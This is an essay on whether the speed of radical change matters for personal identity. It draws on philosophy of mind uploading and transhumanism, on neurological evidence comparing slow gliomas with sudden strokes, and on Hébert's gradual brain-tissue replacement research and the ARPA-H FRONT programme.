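Some philosophers would not count connectedness when judging which future is best for a person. Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, is drawn to the view that a person has most self-interested reason to choose whichever future contains the greatest net welfare for her, whatever she wants now. She imagines Sharon, a gifted painter with recurrent depression who has come to see her illness as something she must bear to have her talent. A drug would end the depressions, but it would also change her personality so that she gave up art. Sharon doesn't want the drug, but after taking it she would have lasting relationships and equally fulfilling work, and she would consider the change an excellent choice. Hawkins thinks most readers will agree that the drug would be good for her.

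If only quality counts, the woman's options score 50 for no change, 140 for the slow change and 150 for the fast one, however little of her remains. Hawkins admits that, without some qualification, too many radical changes count as good on this view. Her example may also be persuasive partly because the woman is depressed, since relieving severe illness is much easier to justify than improving a healthy and contented person.

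*Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed 2018) gives another argument against the discount, which is that anyone who follows it can end up cheating herself. The problem arises because connections fade at different speeds. In a deliberately exaggerated example, Alice loses half of her remaining memory links and a fifth of her remaining character links each day. Her total connectedness falls steeply at first and then more gently, as the longer-lasting traits make up more of what remains. If she weighs future benefits by connectedness, she will therefore be more impatient about delays that are close. A one-day delay that starts tomorrow reduces a benefit to 68% of its value, while one that starts the day after reduces it only to 72%.

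Ahmed shows the harm with starker figures. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, when both days are some way off, she gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday, when Wednesday is close, she gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 on each day, 10 fewer than she first expected. Someone choosing an enhancement schedule could make the same mistake by planning a slow programme with a better result, then accepting a loss to switch to a quicker and worse one as the starting date approached.

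Ahmed considers whether Alice could avoid the problem by becoming more patient at exactly the right rate as she ages, but he finds no good reason why the date should affect how much she cares about her future. A binding plan would also protect her by preventing Tuesday's trade. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to reconsidering the pace every morning than to caring about connectedness when first choosing it.

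### What waiting costs

A slow change takes years, which matters more to people who have fewer left. When final connectedness is 0.8, the woman's score over fifty years is about 5% lower with the slow change than with the fast one. If she had only ten years left, it would be about a quarter lower, at 17.7 instead of 24. Illness or ageing could make the delay even worse. A person whose memory is failing loses connections while she waits, so delaying the change will not keep her as she is. Agar accepts that someone facing death may reasonably take large risks, just as a driver may jump from a car that is speeding towards a cliff.

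Transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits, often apply the point about death to whole populations. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that 150,000 people die every day without access to the enhancements he anticipates, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's regret that most baby boomers will not live long enough to benefit. These deaths are a reason to develop the technology sooner, but not a reason for any one patient to change quickly once it exists.

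Waiting also becomes worse when other people enhance themselves quickly, because some of what makes a life go well depends on one's position relative to others. If a mathematician's colleagues all became geniuses last month, they will solve the good problems before she reaches them. Suppose such competition halves the value of each year that the woman spends unenhanced or in transition. If either route would leave her connectedness at 0.2, the score for refusing falls from 50 to 25 and the score for the slow change falls from 34.7 to 29.3, while the fast change stays at 30. The fast change is now her best choice, but only because the alternatives have become worse. A person under this pressure may be right to hurry and still have reason to resent having to.

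A slow change can also hurt relationships. If one spouse changed in a week and the other took ten years, they might have little to say to each other for most of the decade. Even if both changed quickly, they might not stay close, because they could change in different directions.

### Sceptics about identity as a restraint

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, accepts that a transformation can be too great to benefit the person who undergoes it. An ordinary man might agree that Joseph Haydn had the better life, but he could not become Haydn without losing his own memories, goals and personality. Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman is different because a person could keep all of these and add to them. In his view, the case that identity is preserved is strongest if the change adds capacities without sacrificing old ones, and happens gradually, in steps that the person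 freely and competently chooses. It also helps if the person can still use their old abilities from time to time, keeps their memories and many of their basic desires, stays close to many of the same people, and can fit the transformation into their life story.

Gradual change is thus one of several conditions that Bostrom considers favourable, and he does not require all of them. He argues that technological change should face no stricter standard than migration, a new career or a religious conversion, any of which can be abrupt. The bioethicist Walter Glannon holds that connections could not stretch over a life of 200 years. Bostrom replies that people can have projects lasting centuries, that old people often remember their early adulthood well, and that better memory would remove the problem of forgetting. The last point matters for the worked example because an enhancement that strengthened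 memory might leave someone more connected to her present self than ordinary ageing would.

His most persuasive argument is an analogy with growing up. An adult has far greater capacities than she had as an infant and remembers almost nothing of that time, yet nobody thinks it was bad for her to grow up. If people normally matured into posthumans, we would regard a failure to do so as a misfortune. Agar replies in his letter that most children want to grow up and look forward to doing what their parents do, so it makes sense to judge their choices by what their adult selves will think. Adults who expect no such transformation, he argues, need not defer to an imagined superior who would find their marriages and favourite novels worthless.

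Childhood is also slow. It takes nearly two decades, during which the child goes to school, makes friends and gets used to each new ability, so it is no precedent for an equally large change in an afternoon. Another transhumanist philosopher, Mark Walker, would accept a limit on speed if identity requires gradual change. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, quotes him as saying that he could not then demand an overnight upgrade as a right, but could demand a series of small interventions that would eventually achieve the same result.

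Hughes believes there is no self, and so no identity to protect. He argues, partly from neuroscience, that transhumanists should face what this means for their own plans. He expects long lives and cognitive enhancement to push societies towards moral and legal systems that do not assume lasting selves, though he cannot say what these would look like. He also allows that people might be better off if law and custom kept up the fiction of a self.

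If Hughes is right that no lasting self exists, nobody needs to change slowly to survive. But a woman who wants her friendships and her work to continue may still keep more of them by changing slowly. His view also weakens the usual motive for hurrying, because she would not be there to enjoy the superior life a clinic promises.

Weir develops this tension into a dilemma for transhumanists, who want to become posthuman so that they personally can escape death and live better. Weir argues that this desire makes sense only if identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological relations, such as the presence of a soul. But to explain how someone could survive the replacement of her brain by a machine, transhumanists say that a person is just a pattern of those relations. Weir follows Parfit in thinking that, if they are right, survival deserves much less concern than people ordinarily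 give it.

One reply is that people should transfer their concern for identity to whatever identity turns out to be. The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares them to someone who loves cubes and then learns that cubes are six-sided solids with square faces. That person should come to value such solids, not lose interest in cubes. Weir responds with the example of someone who prizes amethyst because he believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, he can reasonably stop caring about it. Which comparison fits depends on whether people value their survival because they believe in something like a soul, and many people who have never believed in one still want to live.

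Parfit is also less certain here than Weir's use of him implies. He considers the extreme claim that, without a deep further fact, people have no reason for special concern about their own futures, and the moderate claim that connectedness and continuity do provide such a reason. He says he has found no argument that refutes either claim. Someone who holds the moderate claim can consistently want a posthuman future for herself, though she should care about it less as the connections weaken.

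Weir concludes that transhumanists should favour modest enhancements whichever view they take. He argues that if the relations are what matter, transhumanists should preserve as many of them as possible. That claim is too strong, given Parfit's point about the untidiness and the nicotine, but the argument does give them a reason to choose whichever pace keeps more of the connections they value. If identity is a further fact, Weir recommends modesty because nobody can detect whether the fact still holds after a given procedure. Slowness would not remove that uncertainty, since a five-year transfer would be no easier to check than one completed in an afternoon.

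## Is gradual uploading safer than being copied all at once?

Uploading is the clearest test of whether speed matters to survival, because a fast procedure and a slow one could produce exactly the same machine and mind. If the slow one is safer, the reason must lie in the process. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) calls gradual uploading "certainly the safest method" and is reasonably confident that a person would survive it. He leans towards thinking that people could survive an instant upload too, but he would hesitate to try one.

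In the gradual method, a microscopic device attaches to a neuron, learns to imitate it and takes over its work. The process repeats until no neurons remain. In the scan-and-copy method, technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record its neurons and connections layer by layer, and build a working model from the record. Nobody can yet do either with a human brain. The philosophical arguments assume that, in both methods, every artificial part does exactly what its neuron did.

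Survival as an upload would not be worth having if uploads were not conscious. Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that they would be. Suppose chips replace a man's neurons one at a time without changing his behaviour, so he keeps saying that he is conscious. If his consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron or part of one would have ended it. If it faded, he might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that he saw colours. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that the man would stay conscious throughout. Chalmers admits that there is no accepted theory of why brains are conscious, and some theorists hold that only living tissue can be.

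If this argument works, it applies at any pace, because it shows that any machine with the right organisation is conscious, including one that technicians built from a scan. But it leaves open who the conscious being is. A perfect twin would have the same kind of experiences as the man, but the man would still die if someone killed him.

### One per cent a month

Chalmers's argument about identity concerns someone called Dave. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that works in exactly the same way, and after 100 months the whole brain is artificial. The argument runs:

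1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's Dave.
2. If that holds for every month, the Dave of month 100 is the original Dave.
3. So Dave survives as a wholly artificial system.

The second premise relies on the transitivity of identity. The first assumes that replacing 1% of a brain with a perfect substitute could not end anyone's life. Anyone who doubts this can make the steps smaller, down to single neurons. Anyone who still objects would have to say that replacing one neuron can kill a person, in which case the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people without anybody noticing.

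A critic could instead say that survival comes in degrees. Dave would survive almost completely as the next month's Dave, less completely as later ones, and perhaps hardly at all by the end. On this view, a slow schedule only postpones the loss. If surgeons replaced 1% an hour, Dave would fade away in about four days instead of eight years. Chalmers objects that the matter in everyone's brain turns over across the years, so ordinary life might be gradually killing us too. A biological theorist can reply that living tissue normally renews itself, but nothing living replaces Dave's tissue when it dies.

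### From eight years to an instant

Chalmers next speeds up the process, first from years to hours. He supposes that Dave stays awake, to make the case as strong as possible. Replacing a few neurons does not interrupt Dave's consciousness from one moment to the next. If no moment contains an interruption, a single stream of consciousness runs through the whole procedure. Chalmers considers such a stream extremely strong evidence that the same person is still there.

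Chalmers then reduces the hours to minutes and the minutes to seconds. He concedes that at some point the surgeons would be replacing such large pieces from one moment to the next that the argument from continuous consciousness becomes less secure. But if Dave survives an upload that takes minutes, it is hard to see why he would not survive one that takes seconds, or one that replaces his whole brain at once. Chalmers therefore offers a further argument: Dave survives gradual uploading; if he survives that, he survives instant uploading; so he survives instant uploading.

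Even a slow upload would replace neurons quickly. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, calculate that a 100-day procedure would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second. The table extends their calculation to other speeds, assuming 86 billion neurons.

| Time to replace the whole brain | Neurons replaced per second | Share of the brain replaced in a tenth of a second |
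|---|---|---|
| 100 months | about 330 | under 0.000001% |
| 100 days | 10,000 | 0.000001% |
| One day | 1 million | 0.0001% |
| One hour | 24 million | 0.003% |
| One minute | 1.4 billion | 0.17% |
| One second | 86 billion | 10% |

Suppose, as a rough guess, that a moment of experience lasts a tenth of a second. An upload lasting an hour would change almost nothing from one moment to the next, while one lasting a second would change a tenth of the brain. If Dave's survival depends on continuous consciousness, uploading probably becomes dangerous only at some duration under a minute, and taking eight years would be no safer than taking an afternoon.

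An interruption in consciousness may not be fatal, since people seem to survive general anaesthesia. Wiley and Koene doubt that there is a stream of consciousness to interrupt. They also ask why such a stream, if it exists, would survive one procedure and not another when both produce the same brain.

### If the original wakes up

Chalmers sets another argument against his own. Suppose that technicians scanned Dave yesterday and built an upload without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave still has Dave's body, and most people would say that he is Dave and keeps Dave's house and friends. The argument continues:

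1. When the original survives the scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original.
3. So when the scan destroys the original, DigiDave is not Dave.

In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer him into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but the original Jake climbs out of the scanner in his old body, still ill, while the android goes off to live his life. Susan Schneider recounts the story in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*.

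If an instant upload destroys Dave's brain, the argument from gradual replacement implies that he is alive, while the argument from the surviving original implies that he is dead. These conclusions contradict each other if surviving means being numerically the same person, so at least one of the arguments' premises must then be false.

An optimist could say that Dave is whichever later being is most closely related to him. But then whether DigiDave is Dave would depend on whether someone had destroyed BioDave's body in another room. Chalmers prefers to treat the case as a division. Following Parfit, an optimist can say that Dave survives as both beings, although he is identical to neither, and that this kind of survival is what matters. The two arguments then no longer conflict, because only one is about identity. But this reply gives up the claim that Dave himself still exists, and it doesn't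 settle which being owns his house.

Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that intermediate systems transmit identity, as they plausibly do when owners repair a ship plank by plank. In gradual uploading, the intermediate systems are brains that are part neuron and part chip, a stage that instant uploading skips.

A slow process would not necessarily produce these intermediate brains. The devices could spend ten years recording a woman's neurons and building a copy of her brain elsewhere, without replacing anything in her head. She would then be in the same position as Jake. If gradual replacement protects her, it is because the old and new parts work together as one brain.

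### Small steps in speed

Chalmers's acceleration argument is a sorites argument, like the puzzle of the heap, because it moves by small steps across what may be a vague boundary. If Dave survives an upload that lasts an hour, it seems absurd that he would die in one that lasts 59 minutes, and so on down to an instant. But our failure to find a dividing line doesn't show that he would survive an instant upload, any more than it shows that a single grain is a heap.

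The last step, to an instant upload, also differs in kind from the others. Halving the length of a 100-month upload 28 times brings it down to about a second, but no number of halvings brings it to zero, and only an instant upload has no intermediate brains. Those brains may stop mattering before the upload becomes instant, though. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so in an upload lasting a millionth of a second, no signal would have time to pass between the old parts and the new ones.

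Wiley and Koene deny that this is a sorites. In a sorites, everyone agrees that the two ends differ, as a grain differs from a heap, and the puzzle is where the change happens. With uploading, people disagree about whether the two ends differ at all. Wiley and Koene stipulate that slow replacement, instant replacement and scan-and-copy all produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. Someone who thinks that only the slow procedure preserves identity must then accept one of two awkward positions. One is a sharp cut-off, where replacing neurons very slightly faster kills the patient. The other is a blend, where one brain contains, say, 80% of the original person's identity and an atom-for-atom match contains 30%, with a new person making up the rest.

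No measurement could detect either difference. Wiley and Koene therefore think the simpler theory, on which speed is irrelevant, should be the default. They believe that people survive all three procedures, but their main argument is only that people survive either all three or none. A reader who is certain that scan-and-copy is fatal could accept this argument and conclude that slow replacement is fatal too.

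They make a similar argument about distance to connect instant replacement with scan-and-copy. A chip cannot occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces, so even replacement inside the skull moves each neuron's function by some 10 to 100 microns. They say this adds up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres across the whole brain, so a few metres across an operating room should not matter. But nobody travels a kilometre when a thousand people each take a one-metre step, so the total proves little.

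Their argument depends more on the assumption that identical results must have the same status. A forger could match a painting atom for atom without producing the original, because the original has a different history. The same is true of people in Chalmers's twin example.

### Time for new parts to settle in

Clas Weber gives the best defence of gradual uploading in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. He argues that it is reasonable to expect to survive gradual replacement but not instant replacement or scan-and-copy. He starts with ordinary objects. If mechanics replace a car's parts over many years, it is still the same car, but if they throw out every part on one day and assemble the same model from new ones, the result is a new car.

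Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its later ones. A chair is red today largely because it was red yesterday. If a restorer gathered all the matter of a statue that crumbled centuries ago and arranged it as before, the result would be a replica, because the restorer's work, not the statue's earlier state, would explain why it existed.

A new part of a brain does not immediately count as part of the cause of the brain's later states in this sense. It first has to take part in the brain's work and become an old part. Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become old. If one part is replaced per unit of time, 97% of the parts are old at any later stage. The figure is 85% at five parts per unit and 70% at ten. If all 100 parts are replaced at once, it is zero.

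In this model, the share of parts that are still new equals the settling time divided by the length of the procedure. If a chip takes a second to settle in, an upload lasting a minute would keep about 98% of the parts old. If it takes a month, the clinic's five-year transfer would also keep about 98% old, but any upload shorter than a month would end with no old parts. The model therefore implies a speed limit, but the limit could be anything from seconds to years because Weber does not say how long settling takes. A chip might settle in after exchanging a few signals with its neighbours, or only after the brain has learned and remembered things with its help.

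The new parts might also be able to settle in before the old ones are removed. If chips shared the work with living neurons for a year, a surgeon could perhaps switch off all the neurons at once and leave a brain made entirely of parts that had already been in place for a year. Losing half of the system's parts would still be drastic, but patients survive an operation that removes half of the brain.

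Weber accepts that some speeds might leave it indeterminate whether the person survived. He thinks this is no worse for people than for cars, and that anyone who treats people differently needs to explain why. Chalmers had already suggested an explanation: a person's survival seems to be a deeper question than whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship, which may be partly a matter of words.

Weber's conclusion also depends on the theory of identity, and it follows if a person lasts only as long as their mental hardware does. On Parfit's wider versions of the psychological criterion, an accurate scan is as good as gradual replacement. If a person is a whole living organism, scan-and-copy would be fatal because it destroys the body, but instant replacement inside the skull might not be.

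### Moving a person or sending a fax

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Jonah Goldwater (2021) explains why he thinks gradual and instant uploading are different processes, regardless of speed. Scanning a brain and sending the data elsewhere is like faxing a sheet of paper. The machine sends instructions for printing another sheet, and the original stays where it was. Replacing neurons inside a skull is like repairing one sheet bit by bit, and doing the repairs faster does not produce a second sheet.

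Even if Dave could survive having every neuron replaced in a second, this would give him no reason to expect to survive a scan. Goldwater argues that a scan could preserve a person only if a person were an abstract object, like a novel, which survives the burning of its manuscript if a copy exists. If people were like novels, there could be thousands of copies of the same woman, each with an equal claim to be her. On most theories of identity, a person is more like a painting, which is lost when its canvas burns even if copies exist.

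The clinic's transfer to the cloud falls between the two categories. Chalmers's devices could stay in the brain and send their processing to a computer by radio. For five years the woman would think with a system partly in her head and partly in a data centre. Information would leave her body, as in a fax, but there would be no separate copy to start up, because the remote parts would already be doing some of her thinking.

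Joseph Corabi and Schneider are pessimistic about both gradual uploading and copying all at once. They argue that however long an upload takes, there must be a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and a new being comes into existence. They also find it strange that a person could jump from a brain to a computer without passing through the space between. Chalmers replies that there is no such moment if the brain goes from wholly biological to 99% biological, then 98%, and so on. Goldwater thinks the two sides are describing different processes, and he seems to be right. The objection is strong against a machine that starts up only when the data is complete, but much weaker against chips that have been part of a working brain all along.

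In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Mark Walker (2011) accepts that copying loses something but still thinks it can be worth doing. He distinguishes a type from its tokens. The play *Hamlet* is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. Uploading, in his view, destroys the token, the particular embodied person, but preserves the type. In his main example, someone will have a severe stroke within twelve hours, and aliens offer a perfect replica without the faulty arteries, on condition that only one of the two bodies survives. Most of the people Walker asked preferred the replica. This shows that they valued having their memories and character continue, but perhaps not that they expected to be the one who woke up.

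Walker does not discuss speed, but his distinction between type and token makes it relevant. If gradual replacement keeps the same embodied person in existence, it preserves both the type and the token, while scan-and-copy preserves only the type. Someone with years to spare would then have reason to choose gradual replacement, though someone with twelve hours to live might reasonably settle for the copy.

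### What philosophers expect

Professional philosophers are divided on whether a person survives teletransportation, a process that destroys the person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which about 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% towards the view that the person dies. Their answers closely followed their theories of identity. Among those who favoured a psychological theory, 67% chose survival and 22% chose death, compared with 12% and 70% among those who favoured a biological theory.

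*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers's follow-up survey, covered 1,785 philosophers and included a question about whether uploading is death or survival. A little over half of those who answered it accepted or leaned towards death, and a little over a quarter towards survival. Survival may have been less popular for uploading than for teletransportation because uploading also replaces the biological material, which gives people who doubt that a computer can be conscious an extra reason to choose death.

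We can learn little about pace from these figures. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the wording as "brain replaced by digital emulation" and doesn't mention how long the replacement takes. A philosopher who thinks a five-year transfer is safe but an instant one is fatal would have had trouble answering.

### Five years to "Merge"

Schneider's "Merge", an imagined five-year transfer to the cloud, is a hard test for Chalmers's optimism. Dave's surgeons change only what his brain is made of, but Merge also enhances the customer's abilities along the way. Her behaviour will therefore change, so neither she nor her doctors could take unchanged behaviour as a sign that nothing had been lost. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even this kind of enhancement if it altered one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the one before.

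Schneider (2008) is less sure that small steps help. *Future Minds* describes someone who starts with an internet connection in her retina in 2025, becomes posthuman by 2060 through many modest upgrades, and by 2600 hardly differs from a superintelligent AI. No single upgrade looks like suicide, but if one of them removes an essential property, she ceases to exist, even if the overall change takes centuries.

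On the brain-based view, replacing so much tissue would kill the customer. Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" about such views, which means accepting that the dispute over personal identity is unresolved and distrusting confident promises of survival. They want regulators to require sellers of brain enhancements to tell customers about the dispute, much as drug companies disclose medical risks. They model this on genetic testing, where many American medical centres require patients to see a counsellor before the test and again when the results arrive.

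Someone who is determined to upload but unsure which theory of identity is right has a reason to choose gradual replacement. If Wiley and Koene are right, the two methods are equally good or equally bad, and if Weber is right, only the gradual one works. No theory discussed here implies that flawless gradual replacement is worse for identity than flawless copying. But gradual replacement could still be fatal even if it is the safer method, and a person can also choose not to upload at all.

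One practical advantage of gradual replacement is that doctors can stop partway. Schneider proposes a "chip test", in which surgeons replace a part of the brain involved in consciousness and then ask the patient whether any experience has disappeared. A patient who reported losing her sense of colour could refuse the next chip. However, the test would catch only imperfect chips. If a chip imitated its neurons exactly, as Chalmers's argument assumes, the patient would report that all was well even if an experience had disappeared. A patient's reports also cannot settle who she is, as Parfit argued with the Garbo case.

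Turner and Schneider therefore advise people who take the brain-based view seriously to keep their brain tissue and add to it, using biological therapies to make it last longer. A healthy forty-year-old can easily follow this advice, but it is much harder for someone whose brain is failing and who has no effective treatment, because keeping the tissue will not save them either.

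## What happens to patients whose brains are altered quickly or slowly?

Neurologists have evidence on how much the speed of a physical change to the brain matters. A stroke that destroys a speech area within hours can leave a person unable to talk, but a low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour, can destroy the same area over several years while the person goes on talking. Surgeons can then often remove a large piece of brain without causing a lasting deficit.

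For most of the twentieth century, researchers studied recovery mainly in people with strokes. They concluded that the brain consists of highly specialised areas, and that destroying an important one does permanent harm. The glioma patients did not fit this view. In a 2007 review, *Contrasting acute and slow-growing lesions*, Michel Desmurget, François Bonnetblanc and Hugues Duffau compared human and animal studies and concluded that people and animals recover considerably better from slow damage than from sudden damage. They argued that understanding plasticity, the brain's capacity to reorganise itself, requires considering how fast an injury happened.

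### Where the lost function goes

The most direct evidence comes from people who have two operations on the same tumour. While the patient is awake, the surgeon briefly disables one spot on the brain with a small electric current. If the patient stops speaking or moving, the surgeon treats the spot as critical and leaves it intact. *Neuroplasticity*, a review of research on glioma patients, describes spots that were critical at the first operation but not at the second, so other tissue must have taken over their function. Patients with larger tumours showed less of this shift in function between operations, perhaps because their brains had mostly reorganised before the first one.

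Sometimes a function moves only a short distance. *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours* describes a patient whose glioma slowly invaded the primary motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands for movement. The patient's motor area shifted backwards across the groove that normally forms its boundary. In other patients, the opposite side of the brain takes on some of the work. *Plasticity of the Primary Motor Cortex in Patients with Primary Brain Tumors* reviewed past scans of 13 people and found reorganisation in 12. Ten had recruited tissue near the injury, and eight had recruited the motor cortex on the other side. Recruitment of the other side was more common when the tumour was larger, closer to the motor cortex and growing faster.

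Thirteen patients are too few to separate the effect of a tumor's growth speed from the effects of its size and position. Recruiting distant tissue is also not a reliable sign of success. *Role of Functional Imaging Techniques to Assess Motor and Language Cortical Plasticity*, a systematic review, found that people who had a stroke in the language area on the left side of the brain showed extra activity in the matching area on the right more often than glioma patients did. The stroke patients' brains may have been working harder because the original tissue was lost before other tissue could take over.

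### Why time might help

Stroke and glioma patients seem to support opposite theories of the brain. Strokes suggest that each area has its own job, while gliomas suggest that areas can stand in for one another, as the psychologist Karl Lashley argued in the first half of the 20th century. In *Solving the paradox of the equipotential and modular brain*, Keidel, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph (2010) used a simulated neural network to show how one system could produce both results. In their account, the outcome depends on how the areas are connected, how experience changes those connections, and how quickly the damage develops.

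These principles interact in, for example, an area next to the speech area that has some connections that could serve speech but has been tuned to other functions by years of experience. If the speech area disappears overnight, the neighbouring area has to take over an entire unfamiliar function at once. If the speech area loses 1% of its cells at a time, speech stays almost right, and the neighbouring area can learn to correct each small error while still performing its own functions. The simulation shows that these principles can account for the pattern in patients, though real brains may also rely on other mechanisms.

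Strokes and gliomas differ in more than speed. A glioma spreads through the tissue around it, and some neurons inside the tumour may go on working. *Resection of Low-Grade Gliomas in the Face Area* summarises Duffau's view that if a function still depends on tissue within the tumour, removing the tumour causes a permanent deficit. Surgeons map the brain to avoid this. Glioma patients therefore do well partly because surgeons choose which tissue to remove, whereas a stroke destroys whatever the blocked artery supplied.

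The same study found that more than half of the patients who had facial weakness after surgery recovered in under a week. New connections can hardly grow that fast, so the patients may have regained the use of existing pathways, or their brains may have completed the slower part of the reorganisation while the tumour was growing.

Animal experiments can come closer to isolating the effect of speed, because researchers can remove the same brain region from two groups of rats, either in one operation or in two with a recovery period in between. Rats have often done better after two operations, but not for every region. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories, caused a similar syndrome on either schedule. That exception is worrying for anyone who hopes to preserve a person's memories by replacing brain tissue gradually.

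Slow damage can also be devastating, because extra time helps only if the brain has spare capacity to adapt. Alzheimer's disease destroys a mind over years, more slowly than some tumours grow, yet the brain does not compensate for the damage. A glioma begins in one place and leaves healthy tissue elsewhere to take over, whereas dementia eventually damages much of the tissue that might have helped.

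### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Hébert (2022), in *Could an old brain be made young again?*, proposes doing deliberately what gliomas do by accident. Jean Hébert, a neuroscientist, wants to reverse ageing in the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain that supports perception, planning and language. He doubts that drugs or gene therapies could repair the many kinds of random damage that build up in old tissue, so he would replace the tissue with young tissue grown from the patient's own cells. His procedure would repeat a cycle:

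1. Surgeons make the neurons in a small area sensitive to light, then silence them with a laser.
2. They widen the beam over time, so that the patient's brain moves the area's functions elsewhere.
3. They remove the silenced tissue and put immature brain tissue in the gap.
4. The new tissue matures, connects with its surroundings and becomes available for use.

Hébert thinks surgeons could in theory renew the whole brain this way in "a couple of decades" without interrupting function or the self. If that means twenty years, they would replace an average of about 136 neurons a second, less than half the rate at which chips replace the neurons of Chalmers's imaginary patient Dave. The two schemes need time for different reasons. Dave's chips immediately do exactly what his neurons did, so no functions or memories have to move first. Hébert's new tissue arrives blank, so everything the old tissue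 held must already have moved elsewhere. The glioma evidence is therefore directly relevant to Hébert's proposal but doesn't limit how fast perfect chips could be installed.

Hébert's most striking example is a man in his seventies with a tumour the size of an orange across both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, and Hébert reports no change in the man's personality, decision-making, planning or attention. He infers that these functions had moved to new areas. But this is one case, and clinical tests of planning or attention might not detect a change in what the man cared about. When specialists test patients whose gliomas were discovered by chance, before any obvious symptom, they often find subtle mental disturbances.

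The bigger problem is that a patient could keep a function, such as memory, but lose its contents. Hébert says that functions move if the person is using them while the tissue fails. A woman speaks every day, but she may not think about a particular summer with her grandmother for ten years. If surgeons silence the tissue that holds this memory during those years, nothing may prompt her brain to store it elsewhere. She could finish the treatment with perfect speech and a normal score on every memory test, but having lost much of her own past. On Parfit's account, such distinctive memories are among the connections that should count most.

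Going slower would not necessarily help her. A memory she never recalls would get no more practice in forty years than in twenty. Having her revisit old photographs, friends and places before each operation might help more, but nobody knows whether recalling a memory helps preserve it the way speaking helps preserve speech.

Philosophers who tie a person to a living organism or brain should find this proposal easier to accept than silicon replacement, because living tissue would replace living tissue and her body would stay alive throughout. But it would go well beyond the body's normal cell replacement, since most neurons in the neocortex last a lifetime. Those who tie a person to the brain would have to decide whether it can remain the same organ after losing cells it does not normally replace.

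### What grafts can do in animals

Hébert acknowledged in 2022 that existing transplants lacked essential cell types, had a disorganised structure and were unlikely to function normally. *An In Vivo Platform for Rebuilding Functional Neocortical Tissue* (Quezada, Ward and colleagues, 2023), a paper from his laboratory, describes a method for testing better ones in adult mice. The grafts readily developed blood vessels and connected with the surrounding brain, and in the visual cortex some of their neurons began to respond to what the mouse saw. But the researchers noted that nobody had yet shown that the circuits in a transplant could encode anything useful to the animal.

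Other groups have had similar results with human tissue. *Structural and functional integration of human forebrain organoids* (2023) reports that organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells, became part of the visual system after they were put into large injuries in the visual cortex of adult rats. In *Transplantation of Human iPS Cell-derived Cerebral Cortical Neurons Promotes Fine Motor Recovery*, mice that received human neurons after a stroke regained some fine control of movement. However, a graft can help an animal recover in several ways, including by supporting the tissue that survived, so better movement does not prove that the new neurons store the skill.

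*Scientists replace mouse cortex with human brain tissue to study neurological disorders* (Dolan, 2026) describes the largest replacement so far among these experiments. Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford grew human tissue in place of the cortex in genetically modified mice. The human cells multiplied, formed long-distance connections and responded to injury. Pașca wanted a way to study human brain disorders in a living animal. Hébert's plan requires carrying existing memories and habits from old tissue into new, which Pașca was not trying to do.

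New tissue might also change an animal's temperament. *Brain Organoid Transplantation*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which researchers injected organoids into the medial prefrontal cortex of mice, a region involved in emotion and goals. Eight weeks later, these mice froze more than other mice in a test of learned fear, though they moved about normally. A second team put grafts into a region that handles touch and found no such difference. The reviewers suggest that the location of the grafts may explain the different results. If so, a patient could keep all her abilities after a prefrontal graft and still become more fearful.

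A direct test of Hébert's idea would be to train adult animals in a task, replace the relevant tissue in small stages while they kept practising, and then briefly switch off the grafts. If the animals lost the skill and regained it when the grafts came back on, the skill would depend on the new tissue. Hébert himself proposes a version of the switching-off step. A second group given the same replacement in a single operation would show whether the slow schedule mattered.

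### What the US government is paying for

In July 2025, the US health department announced Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT), a five-year programme run by its research agency ARPA-H and managed by Hébert. FRONT is not an anti-ageing project, though Hébert's involvement can make it look like one. MIT Technology Review, which visited his laboratory in 2024, described his larger aim of replacing the brain slowly enough for memories and self-identity to relocate. It noted that few researchers accept the strategy, even among those who study ageing. One said that it "sounds completely insane" on the surface, but was surprised by how good a case Hébert made.

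FRONT funds the narrower goal of repairing damage from strokes, injuries and neurodegenerative disease. ARPA-H's *FRONT Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* restricts the work to the neocortex and requires every team to address at least one kind of focal damage, or damage in a particular place. ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team* announced that the agency had chosen a group led by the company Sophrosyne Biosciences. According to ARPA-H's *Beyond Supportive Therapy*, the group will start with strokes in the motor cortex. It aims to produce reliable grafts and to begin the talks with the US drug regulator that precede an application to test a treatment in people.

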